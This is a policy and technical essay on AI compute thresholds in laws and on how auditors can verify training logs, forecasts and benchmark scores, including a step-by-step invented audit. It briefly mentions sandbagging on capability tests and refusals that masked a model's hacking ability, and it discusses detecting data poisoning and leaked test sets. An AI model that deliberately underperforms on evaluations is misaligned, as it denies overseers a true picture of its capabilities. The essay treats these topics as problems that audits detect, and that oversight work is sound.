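The order's threshold remained in use after the order ended. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* traces the high compute thresholds in US bills back to the order. It describes them as floating-point operations per second, which is a common mistake. Operations per second measure a chip's speed, whereas the thresholds count all the operations used to train a model.

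### What US state laws ask for

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes fine-tuning, RL and other material changes that the developer makes later. The heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, legislators narrowed the bill by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million, removing independent audits that would have started in 2030, and excluding models below the compute threshold.

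Large developers must publish a safety framework, a report on each new frontier model and summaries of their risk assessments. They must also report serious incidents. The California Legislature added a requirement that developers send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company, and exempted these assessments from public records requests. The attorney general can seek civil penalties.

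SB 53 lets developers calculate for themselves whether the law covers a model, and it doesn't require them to disclose the compute figure or the calculation. If a model's training compute came to 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations by one method and 1.1 × 10²⁶ by another, the model could stay outside the law without anyone else knowing that the case was close. A short filing that gave the figure and the method would reveal such cases and take little effort.

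New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also lists Illinois among the states with frontier AI laws, and describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

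| Law | Compute threshold | Compute figure | Test results | Training logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²³ and 10²⁵ | Yes | Yes, above 10²⁵ | Only on request |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10²⁶ | No set figure, but plans for the run | Yes | No |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | No | Summaries | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | No | Summaries | No |

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, and a decree sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP of cumulative training compute. Developers of systems above it have to identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life, prepare for safety incidents and send the results to the science ministry, but they do not have to submit training logs.

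### Proposals that would reach further

California already has two laws on AI auditors, but neither requires a developer to hire one. SB 813 creates a voluntary system of state-approved verifiers, and AB 1405 sets up a registry and standards for auditors from 2029 (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). In November 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations for mandatory independent testing and verification at every stage of training, development and deployment. Verifiers could hardly do this without some access to training records. The recommendations would also let the state order emergency shutdowns and cap the use of AI that develops its own successors.

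These are recommendations, and new laws could take a while. According to Moses, California bills usually take effect the following January unless two-thirds of legislators vote for an urgency clause or the state uses another route, such as an executive order.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that three bills before Congress in early December 2026 would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, with the power to block dangerous ones. These evaluations would mainly produce test results. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they would be in the best position to see logs as a run progresses.

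Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) described its July version, H.R. 9925, as potentially the country's first comprehensive framework for frontier AI. The revised version adds a category for catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*). That risk depends on what a model can do for AI research, which training compute predicts poorly.

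The White House may require outside audits before Congress does. Its SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. Whether those auditors can check a compute figure will depend on what their contracts allow them to see.

### Frontier models below the US threshold

On December 4, 2026, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's co-founder and chief architect, wrote on X that people tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models. According to 机器之心, he said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of capability, each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less.

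The statement fits an earlier one, which Willison (2025) quotes from a note by Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI. Mollick wrote that Anthropic had told him Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. The two claims are consistent. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, with the chip speed and utilisation used above, $30 million buys about 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $140 million.

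Some outsiders had made much higher estimates. *my picture of the present in ai*, a LessWrong page, includes an estimate of about 10²⁷ FLOP for Claude Mythos. The estimate assumes 300 megawatts of chips, enough for about 200,000 H100s, running at 40% utilisation for three months. The arithmetic is correct and gives 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If Mythos was among the models McCandlish meant, the estimate was at least 13 times too high, most likely because the run used fewer chips or less time. But McCandlish said "most", so Mythos may be an exception. Either way, the size of a company's data centres is weak evidence of how much of that capacity it used for a particular model.

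Some of these models may fall under California's law. McCandlish referred to the compute of single training runs, while SB 53 also counts compute from later fine-tuning and RL. A model that took 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to pretrain and another 3 × 10²⁵ in RL would be a frontier model under the law, even though neither stage reached 10²⁶. Only Anthropic could provide the breakdown by model and stage needed to show how many models are in this position.

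Kaplan made a stronger claim the same day. According to 机器之心, he argues that better algorithms now produce most of the growth in capability, so total training compute is much less informative about a model than its pretraining loss. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run above 10²⁶ FLOP, even without limiting the speed of its research. It would still need enormous amounts of compute for experiments, synthetic data and RL.

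This is a serious problem for the US state laws. Suppose the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. A model trained in 2026 could then match one that needed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2023 using only 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below even the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The EU can still designate the newer model as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities. California's definition doesn't allow this, although a state department must review the definition every year and can recommend changes to the legislature.

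Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵. Because the change would bring more of the company's own models under the law, its account of them is more credible. But at the assumed rate of progress, a tenfold cut would offset only about two years of better algorithms. Lawmakers would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each cut would cover more developers whose models are well behind the frontier.

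### What a declared figure can support

A compute figure is useful for checking a loss forecast because small errors in compute have little effect on the predicted loss. On the curve in the earlier worked example, a 30% error in compute changes the predicted loss by only about 0.01. An estimate that meets the Commission's standard is therefore accurate enough to check most loss forecasts, but not those meant to be accurate to the third decimal place.

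An auditor can also use the compute figure to check whether the account of a run is consistent. If the declared tokens, parameters, chip-days and energy imply very different totals, at least one of them is wrong or covers different work. Totals that agree are good evidence of the run's size, provided the underlying records are genuine.

Declared training compute is much weaker evidence about capability. Two developers could declare 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the same year and have models of very different quality, because one had better data or better methods. The figure is even less useful for comparing models trained a few years apart. It also doesn't put an upper limit on what a model can do with a lot of inference compute.

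An auditor should therefore be less reassured by a low compute figure than worried by a high one. A model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP deserves close testing whatever its developer predicts. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP could be ordinary, or it could be a very efficient model distilled from a frontier system.

### The case for compute as a first filter

Most defenders of compute thresholds accept that compute is an imperfect proxy, as does the European Commission. The Commission prefers compute because it combines model size and the amount of training data in a single number that developers can estimate fairly easily. Listing all the capabilities that make a model general-purpose would be impractical.

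Caputo (2025) stresses that governments can track who is scaling up, because training at scale takes scarce chips and a great deal of energy. Scaling laws then let them roughly predict the size of the next advance and prepare for its possible risks. Caputo ties this to the period when pretraining drove progress. McCandlish's disclosure suggests that the predictions have become less reliable since then, even if the chips are as easy to track as before.

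Sandbagging, poor tools or too few attempts can lower a capability test score, but they don't affect the number of operations used in training. The compute figure is also available before training starts, when a regulator can still ask for a testing schedule and a dated forecast.

Critics object that any fixed threshold gives developers a reason to stay just below it. A developer could end a run at 9.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or rely more on distillation if the law doesn't count the compute used to train the larger model. Small specialised models can also be dangerous even if they take little compute to train, which is why the 2023 order set a much lower threshold for models trained on biological data.

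The right compute threshold depends on what developers must do once they cross it. The threshold can be low if they only have to file a compute figure and a test plan, because a false alarm then does little harm. If they need a licence, lawmakers will come under pressure to set the threshold high, and it will then miss efficient models. The compute figure is easy to obtain but only loosely related to risk, so its best use would be to set a low threshold for filing, with test results deciding which developers face the heavier duties.

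Kaplan's point that frontier developers still need vast amounts of compute for research suggests another filter, the total compute a company uses across all its work. Outsiders can already estimate something close to this. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) covers the compute that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI use for research and for answering users. Nobody could learn about a particular model from a company-wide total, and the total would include experiments with no bearing on safety. But a developer could not reduce it by splitting its work into smaller runs, and it would identify the few companies whose training records are most worth inspecting.

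## How to establish that training records are genuine

An inspector who obtains a company's training records still has to find out whether they are complete and true. Selective reporting is probably more common than forgery and can mislead just as badly. The easiest safeguards address the most likely problems. Proving that a developer carried out the training it describes is much harder, and researchers have done so only for small models.

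### How a record can mislead

A forecast is worthless as evidence if the developer wrote it after seeing the result, and weak if the developer made several and showed only the one that came true. If a developer makes ten independent forecasts and each has a one-in-five chance of coming close by luck, the chance that at least one does is 89%. Choosing among test sets after seeing the scores has the same effect.

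Missing runs are another problem, because a series of small runs shows a cleaner trend when those that broke it are left out. Test text in the training data makes losses and scores look better than the model's real ability warrants, often without the developer knowing. Someone could also alter the log afterwards, and no single safeguard covers all of these problems.

### Publishing a hash of the forecast

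A developer can prove when it made a forecast without revealing it at the time. It puts the file through a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any file into a string of 64 characters:

$$h = H(\text{forecast file} \,\|\, r)$$

Before training starts, the developer adds a long random number *r* to the end of the file and publishes *h*, the hash of the result. Changing one comma in the file would produce a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. The developer releases the file and *r* afterwards, so anyone can recompute the hash and compare it with *h*.

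The file needs a random number because short forecasts are easy to guess. If it contained only a loss to two decimal places, a competitor could hash every value from 0.00 to 12.00 almost instantly and see which one matched. The file should also include the formula, the results of the small runs, the rule for leaving runs out and a hash of the held-out text. The hash of the text lets the developer keep it private but prevents them from switching to an easier one later.

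The date of a developer's hashed forecast has to come from someone else, such as a timestamping service. If the file matches the hash, it existed on that date and hasn't changed since. The developer may still have made other forecasts, but it could remove most of that doubt by numbering its hashes in one public register and promising to publish the files behind all of them by a fixed date.

All this takes almost no effort, and it would have made up for the lack of a public copy of GPT-4's predictions. Marin posted its forecasts publicly, which works just as well for a developer that doesn't need to hide them from competitors.

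### Logs that nobody can quietly change

Ojewale and colleagues use hashes to protect a whole log. Each entry $e_i$ holds a time, the type of event, the model and dataset concerned, and the details. The software hashes it together with the previous entry's hash:

$$h_i = H(e_i \,\|\, h_{i-1})$$

An auditor recomputes the hash chain from the first entry. If someone has changed or removed an entry in the middle, the hashes stop matching at that point. The chain gives little protection against someone who can rewrite all of it, so Ojewale and colleagues suggest anchoring it to an outside timestamping service. If the developer deposits the latest hash there every day, an auditor can detect any later change to entries more than a day old.

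The log also has entries for human decisions, such as approvals and exceptions, which give the reason and the name of whoever made the decision. When a developer leaves a small run out of a fit, it could record the reason there at the time.

Ojewale and colleagues built a small demonstration of logging software that attaches to an ordinary training script. It can't establish that an entry was true when the software wrote it, and it covers only the runs that use it. Recording each run when it starts would help reveal abandoned runs, because they would leave entries with no results. *SciCheck* describes a stricter version, in which a researcher posts a full plan before each run they want verified, and the ledger keeps both accepted and rejected attempts. But earlier experiments stay off the ledger, so an auditor looking for missing small runs would still have to compare the log with records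 of chip use.

### Measuring loss on text the developer has never seen

The simplest check on logged losses is to measure some of them again. An auditor runs the developer's held-out text through saved checkpoints and compares the results with the log. For ten checkpoints and 10 million tokens, this would take about two millionths of the compute used to pretrain the K2-Horizon flagship.

Checking the model's loss on held-out text doesn't help if that text leaked into the training data. The auditor therefore also needs its own text, written after the training data's cutoff date. The developer should publish a hash of the final weights before seeing this text, so that it can't train the model on it. Because the two texts differ in difficulty, the auditor also needs an earlier model's losses on both for comparison.

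| Model | Developer's text | Auditor's text |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| New model | 0.80 | 0.97 |

The new model improved by 0.10 on the developer's text but only 0.03 on the auditor's. Leakage would explain this gap, but so would an honest decision to train on more text of the kind in the developer's test set. The auditor could distinguish the two explanations by adding new text of that kind to its own test set, such as code the company wrote last month.

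A developer that won't give an auditor access to its weights could still prove its model's loss with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) designed such a proof in *zkLLMPoT*. The developer commits to its weights, the auditor chooses the text, and the developer returns the loss with a proof that those weights produced it. The paper's estimate for 512 tokens is 41 to 59 seconds to generate the proof for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The auditor can check the proof in under half a second.

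These times are sums of benchmarks for separate components, run on synthetic inputs, so a complete proof may take longer. An auditor would also need more than 512 tokens to measure the loss precisely. If the loss on individual tokens has a standard deviation of 2 nats, the average over 512 tokens has a standard error of about 0.09. Reducing that to 0.01 takes 40,000 tokens, or about 80 proofs, which would take nearly three hours for the largest model. That is feasible, but the proofs cover only the finished weights and can't confirm how the developer trained them.

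### Repeating parts of the run

A verifier can check the training itself by repeating some of it. The verifier loads a saved checkpoint, trains on the logged batches and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed this method in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), partly to settle who owns a stolen model. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) applied the idea to enforcing rules on large training runs, and pointed out that developers would be unwilling to reveal their data and weights.

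*SciCheck* measures the mismatch as a share of how far the weights moved:

$$e = \frac{\lVert \hat{W} - W_{\text{end}} \rVert}{\lVert \hat{W} - W_{\text{start}} \rVert}$$

$W_{\text{start}}$ and $W_{\text{end}}$ are the logged checkpoints, and $\hat{W}$ is the verifier's result. For an honest segment, *e* should be close to zero. If a share *s* of the segments is fabricated and the verifier picks *k* at random, the chance of catching at least one is

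$$P \ge 1-(1-s)^k$$

To catch 95% of runs that are 10% fabricated, a verifier has to check 29 segments, however long the run is. The share of the run this covers depends on how many checkpoints the developer keeps. With a checkpoint every 250 steps, the K2-Horizon flagship's 450,000 pretraining steps would divide into 1,800 segments, and 29 of them would be 1.6% of the run. With a checkpoint every 5,000 steps, which is what the K2 Team usually kept, 29 segments would be almost a third of the run. If only 1% of the run were fabricated, the verifier might need to check 299 segments, or 17% of the run even with a checkpoint every 250 steps.

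In *SciCheck*'s experiments, repeating ten segments of training caught every run that was half fabricated, but missed 31% to 49% of those that were 10% fabricated. The best detector based on statistics in the log, such as the loss and the size of the gradients, did little better than chance, so a realistic appearance is almost no evidence that a log is genuine. Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computing time as retraining the model, mostly because the verifier first trained a reference model. Repeating the segments took less than 1.5 seconds, but these models had at most 500,000 parameters.

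### Cheaper tests and continuous checks

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a way to screen every segment without repeating it. They found that a model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than similar new text, and that this advantage fades. Each checkpoint should therefore do unusually well on the batches that came just before it. Testing this on 1% of the text adds about 1.3% to the compute of the run. The verifier can then repeat the segments that look suspicious.

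"Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data" also proposes deriving the starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the dataset, which makes it much harder to invent a false training record for a finished model. The paper tests the method on a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 and on Pythia models of up to one billion parameters. The memorization effect was clearer in larger models but seemed weaker late in training, when the learning rate is low.

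The method doesn't cover RL, because nobody knows the training data in advance. This is a serious gap now that RL accounts for so much of the progress. The method also misses small additions of data, so it would usually miss a leaked test set.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that checks a training run while it is under way. For every update, the software signs an entry containing compact fingerprints of the data and of the weights before and after. It also repeats a random 1% of updates. In models of up to 2 billion parameters, this detected nearly all data changes that were large enough, based on earlier research, to poison a model. A verifier can also check whether a particular passage was in the training data, which is the most direct way to look for leaked test questions. Because the software compares hashes, it should find exact copies but not reworded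 ones.

Training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. An extra 19% would add about $27 million to a $140 million run, which is a lot to pay for an audit. The practical version also relies on a sealed program running on the developer's own machines. Liu and Sharma assume the developer can't forge what this program does, but a sceptical regulator might not accept that.

### When the same calculation gives different results

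Even if a log is genuine, rerunning the training may not reproduce it exactly. *Hawkeye* (2026) gives an example of the same calculation coming to 0 on one Nvidia chip and 0.0020 on another. Such differences can add up over many steps, so the verifier has to allow some error or remove the differences.

*PoTS* (2025), a method for checking steps during training, sets the allowed error from the variation between the auditor's own repeat runs. It is hard to set a limit that accepts honest runs and rejects false ones. For one type of image model in *SciCheck*, the limit on *e* ranged from 0.05 to 0.84, and a partly fabricated segment passed.

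*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a way to remove the differences that arise when an auditor repeats a training run on another type of chip. The trainer computes at higher precision than it needs, rounds the intermediate results and shares some of its rounding decisions with the auditor. This gave identical results on three types of Nvidia chip, for models of up to 117 million parameters.

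*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) reports a smaller slowdown when the developer repeats the steps on its own hardware. Exact repeatability slowed a 7-billion-parameter model by 1.6% to 8.2%, compared with OPEN-1B's fivefold slowdown. But with existing repeatable software, one common way of splitting a large model across chips would lose 64% to 89% of its communication bandwidth.

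### Proving a frontier run

A zero-knowledge proof of every training step would avoid revealing the data or weights, but existing methods are far too slow. Liang and colleagues cite a system that needs 882 seconds per step for a network of 10 million parameters. At that rate, proving as many steps as the K2-Horizon flagship took would require more than 12 years, even for a network this small.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose proving only randomly chosen training steps. The developer would commit to its data, design and starting weights, then publish hashes of intermediate calculations during the run. Devices on the network would separately record traffic between the machines, so the auditor wouldn't have to rely on the developer's records alone. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a 405-billion-parameter model.

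Nobody has built the full system. Its designers expect a proof of concept to take about 36 months, which would be mid-2029, and list 13 open problems. The design also leaves out RL and models that use only some of their parameters for each token, so it wouldn't yet cover Marin's largest model. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a similar system of network recordings and random samples, but would have the evidence examined in facilities cut off from outside networks, with zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback.

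### The access each safeguard needs

Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance and what auditors would typically see at each. At level 1, auditors can query several versions of a model and see token probabilities. They can use these to measure loss if the developer includes the base model and returns probabilities for text the auditors supply. Level 2 adds samples of training logs, compute records and parts of the training data. Level 3 adds the weights, full training data and logs with cryptographic evidence of their origin, including proof of training. At level 4, tamper-evident logging covers the whole infrastructure, and auditors inspect the hardware.

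| Safeguard | Level with enough access | Largest published use described here |
|---|---|---|
| Dated forecast | None needed once it is public | Marin's 535-billion-parameter model, without a hash |
| Append-only log | 2 for samples, 3 for all of it | Small demonstration |
| Loss on new text | 1, with token probabilities | Ivanov's 19 open-weight models |
| Zero-knowledge proof of loss | None beyond the proof | Component tests for models of up to 13 billion parameters |
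| Repeating sampled steps | 3 | 2 billion parameters |
| Proof of a frontier run | 4 | Design only |

By January 2026, auditors had run early pilots only at level 1. Brundage and colleagues recommended level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers, with each audit costing roughly $1 million or more. They thought that, with enough investment, level 3 might be feasible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027. The late 2027 date looks optimistic if level 4 depends on proofs that are still about three years from a first demonstration.

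Level 2 would help auditors catch the most likely problems, which are careless records and selective reporting of favourable test results, but they would have to assume that the samples were representative. They could still miss an undisclosed training run. They would have a good chance of finding one only at level 3, with a full account of the company's compute.

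## Testing a developer's forecast against the records, step by step

An auditor who has good reason to trust a developer's records can use them to test the developer's forecast. The audit, developer and figures in this example are invented.

Before training, the developer filed a dated forecast with an outside body. It expected a final loss of 0.90 on held-out code, with an 80% interval of 0.88 to 0.92, and planned to use 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pretraining. It also forecast the last pretraining checkpoint's scores on exam questions, coding problems and hacking challenges. It promised to run these tests after each quarter of the planned compute and again after RL, and to tighten security if any version of the model solved 45% of the hacking challenges.

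### Step 1: Refit the small runs

The developer trained three small models with a millionth, a hundred-thousandth and a ten-thousandth of the planned compute. Their logged losses are 1.794, 1.549 and 1.354. The auditor fits the usual three-constant formula and gets the curve from the earlier worked example, with the planned compute set to 1:

$$L = 0.6 + 0.3\,C^{-0.1}$$

The forecast of 0.90 therefore follows from the small runs. The auditor needs the losses to at least three decimal places, because the same fit to losses rounded to two places (1.79, 1.55 and 1.35) would give a forecast of 0.83.

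The interval of 0.88 to 0.92 is probably too narrow. As in the earlier example, curves that level off at 0.5 or 0.7 fit these runs almost as well, and they forecast 0.87 and 0.93, which are both outside the interval. The auditor should write down this judgment before looking at the final loss, since afterwards it could look like an excuse for the developer.

### Step 2: Convert the surprise into compute

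The final loss is 0.87, which is 0.03 below the forecast and just outside the interval. To see how large a surprise this is, the auditor works out how much compute the original recipe would have needed to reach it:

$$0.87 = 0.6 + 0.3\,C^{-0.1}$$

$$C^{-0.1} = \frac{0.27}{0.3} = 0.9$$

$$C = 0.9^{-10} \approx 2.9$$

The model is as good as one trained with the original recipe on about 2.9 times the planned compute, or 5.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Using only the slope of the curve at 0.90 would give 2.7 times, because it ignores how the curve flattens.

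Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes the same calculation as a natural way for companies to measure algorithmic progress. If a new model used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and last year's methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match it, the new methods are about three times as efficient. He guesses that rumours of tenfold yearly gains come from calculations like this.

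The answer depends heavily on the irreducible loss. The curve that levels off at 0.5 predicts a loss of almost exactly 0.87 at the planned compute, while the one that levels off at 0.7 reaches that loss only at about 17 times as much compute. The auditor should report that range until further evidence narrows it.

### Step 3: Find out where the surprise came from

The auditor starts with compute because it is the easiest explanation to check. The tokens, parameters and chip-days all show that the developer trained longer than planned and used 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. On the curve the developer filed, that lowers the expected loss to 0.892, which explains only 0.008 of the 0.03 difference.

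The auditor next checks whether the curve was poorly fitted by asking for one more run of the original recipe, at 1% of the planned compute. The filed curve predicts a loss of 1.075 for this run, while the curves that level off at 0.5 and 0.7 predict 1.063 and 1.090. The result is 1.075, so the filed curve looks right. At $2 per chip-hour and the chip speed and utilisation assumed earlier, this run would cost about $280,000.

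The log also shows that the developer changed the data mix halfway through the large run. A second run with 1% of the compute, and the same change at its own halfway point, reached a loss of 1.055. The original recipe would have needed 1.55 times as much compute to reach that loss.

The auditor then searches the training data for the held-out files and finds 2% of them. When the auditor removes those files from the held-out set, the final loss rises to 0.875. The small models' losses barely change, so the remaining text is about as difficult as before.

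| Explanation | Record that tests it | Finding | Worth in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| More compute | Tokens, parameters and chip-days | 30% over plan | 1.3 times |
| Poor fit | A new run of the original recipe | On the filed curve | None |
| Better data | The same run with the new mix | Loss lower by 0.020 | 1.55 times |
| Leaked test text | A search of the training data | 2% of files leaked | 1.2 times |
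| Better method | Code versions and small runs with each change | No recorded change | None found |

Multiplying the three factors gives 2.4, which leaves a factor of about 1.2 unexplained. An unrecorded change of method could account for it, as could a benefit from the new data that grows with scale. Davidson gives the made-up example of a design that saves 10% at 10²⁰ FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. Small runs are therefore good evidence that a change helped, but estimates of the benefit based on them can be wrong at larger scale.

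When data and training recipes change together, the auditor needs runs with each combination to separate their effects. Patel and Han did this for public recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025 in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026). At 10¹⁹ FLOP per model, newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of by loss because the training data differed.

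Outsiders have to guess how much each cause contributed to a capability gain. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* discusses the sudden improvement in Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research and said it had interviewed the people involved, but it shared the details only with external reviewers. The article quotes Ryan Greenblatt, who suspected that larger or better pretraining was a major cause. Both could be right, and a developer could measure each contribution using the compute log and a few small runs.

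### Step 4: Compare the benchmark scores

The developer ran its last scheduled test at 100% of the planned compute but kept training to 130%, so it has no scores for the final pretraining checkpoint. The auditor has to run the tests on a saved copy of that checkpoint.

The neighbouring checkpoints are worth testing too. On one test in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, the open model OLMo 3 32B scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 82% after 2.21 trillion. An auditor who tested only the middle checkpoint would have been badly misled, though ordinary benchmarks usually change more smoothly.

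| Test | Forecast and 80% interval | Last pretraining checkpoint | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 78% (75% to 81%) | 80% | 84% |
| Coding problems | 52% (44% to 60%) | 63% | 81% |
| Hacking challenges | 30% (15% to 45%) | 33% | 24% |

The coding score is 11 points above the forecast. To find out why, the auditor puts the actual loss into the developer's filed curve for converting loss into scores, which gives a score of 56%. The lower loss therefore explains about 4 of the 11 points. The rest may come from extra code in the new data or from leaked coding problems. Newly written problems would help tell these apart.

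The exam and hacking scores are both within their forecast intervals. This supports the exam forecast more strongly, because its interval is only 6 points wide. The hacking forecast would have counted as a success whether the model solved 15% of the challenges or 45%.

### Step 5: Assign the later gains to a stage

The auditor tests the finished model on the same tasks, and with the same tools and inference budget, as the forecast. Changing only the set of tests can change the result. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* notes that Anthropic calculated Opus 4.8's capability index score from 11 evaluations instead of 25, and that the other models' values on the new chart shifted slightly.

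The finished model scores 18 points higher on coding than the last pretraining checkpoint, so the later stages produced that gain. But its hacking score is 9 points lower. An auditor who stopped there might conclude that the model was less dangerous after RL.

Low scores are a good reason to read the transcripts. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which scores were unexpectedly low on 40 hacking challenges, each attempted ten times. In some transcripts, the model declined key steps as "too dangerous". A keyword search found only some of these refusals because their wording varied.

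In the invented audit, the finished model refused 70 of the 200 hacking challenges. A version without refusal training solved 47%. The later training stages therefore raised the model's hacking ability by about 14 points, but the finished model's score did not show this gain because of the refusals.

To separate the effects of RL from those of inference compute, the auditor repeats the tests with a larger inference budget. Public scores rarely allow this separation. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that heavier RL, more inference compute and written reasoning all arrived within a few months of each other. Progress sped up on other measures but not on WeirdML V2, which allows five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent RL has not focused on such restricted setups.

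### What the auditor can conclude

The records clearly show that the forecast followed from the small runs, that the developer used 30% more compute than planned, that some test text leaked, and that the developer did not test the last part of pretraining. None of these conclusions depends on a close judgement about what the model can do.

On 200 hacking challenges, a 47% score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the true figure could be below the 45% threshold. The developer should tighten security while the auditor runs more challenges. Coding should also be retested on new problems before anyone treats the extra points as real ability.

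If the loss had matched the forecast exactly, the auditor would still have had to run the hacking tests. A loss far below the forecast should lead to earlier and broader tests, because the developer made its capability forecasts for a weaker model.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings state their assumptions and expire when those assumptions no longer hold. Here, the finding on hacking should expire as soon as the developer resumes RL. Brundage and colleagues also think companies should have a structured chance to correct factual errors, which could quickly resolve the problem of the missing record of a change in method.

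### Scoring forecasts across several models

One successful forecast is weak evidence that a developer forecasts well. Suppose a good forecaster's 80% intervals contain the result 80% of the time, and a poor forecaster's contain it 50% of the time. The good forecaster is only 1.6 times as likely as the poor one to get a single forecast right, but about seven times as likely to get exactly eight out of ten right.

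That calculation assumes independent forecasts, but several scores from one model aren't independent because an unexpectedly low loss tends to raise them all. An auditor therefore needs forecasts for several models to measure coverage, the share of results that fall within the stated intervals.

Coverage alone rewards vague forecasts. A developer that forecasts a score between 0% and 100% will always be right. Statisticians discourage this with the interval score, which adds a penalty for misses to the interval's width:

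$$S = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l-y,\,0) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y-u,\,0)$$

Here *l* and *u* are the ends of the interval, *y* is the result, and α is 0.2 for an 80% interval. Lower scores are better. The coding forecast gets 16 for its width and 30 for missing by 3 points, a total of 46. The hacking forecast gets 30 for its width alone, and the range from 0% to 100% gets 100. Over many forecasts, a developer scores best by stating the interval it really believes.

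The auditor of Model D should also compare the developer's average error with that of a simple trend line, which assumes that each model's loss falls by as much as the previous model's did.

| Model | Developer's forecast | Trend line | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.06 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| D | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

The small runs have not yet made the developer's forecasts any better than simple extrapolation. The developer's average error is 0.015, less than 2% of the loss, while the trend line's is 0.0125. If the auditor recalculates the forecast for D with the compute the developer actually used, the developer's average error falls to 0.013, about the same as the trend line's.

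All four forecasts were also too high, so each model was better than the developer expected. If errors in either direction were equally likely, all four would be too high about 6% of the time. This isn't conclusive, but the auditor should be wary when the developer next forecasts that a model will stay below a dangerous level. Experienced forecasters also underestimate models. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher found her January 2026 forecasts for software engineering much too conservative a month later.

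Extrapolating a trend gives accurate forecasts until the trend changes. According to Cotra and Denain, OpenAI's loss began falling about seven times as fast in early 2026, which simple extrapolation would have missed. A dated forecast of that change would have been much more impressive than several accurate forecasts during the slow years before it.

### External reviews that used training records

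No outside reviewer appears to have published a full audit of this kind. METR's reviews come closest, and they have moved from relying on developers' answers to examining internal data. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an "assurance checklist" for GPT-5, and OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that the measured capabilities were not misleading.

METR (2026) later reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, relying partly on evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests. But it found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a "no". An auditor should likewise report separately whether a claim is true and whether the developer's records support it.

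METR then got much deeper access to Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked there for eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which METR lists pretraining and RL metrics, training compute, internal models' scores, and forecasts of a future model's metrics among the data.

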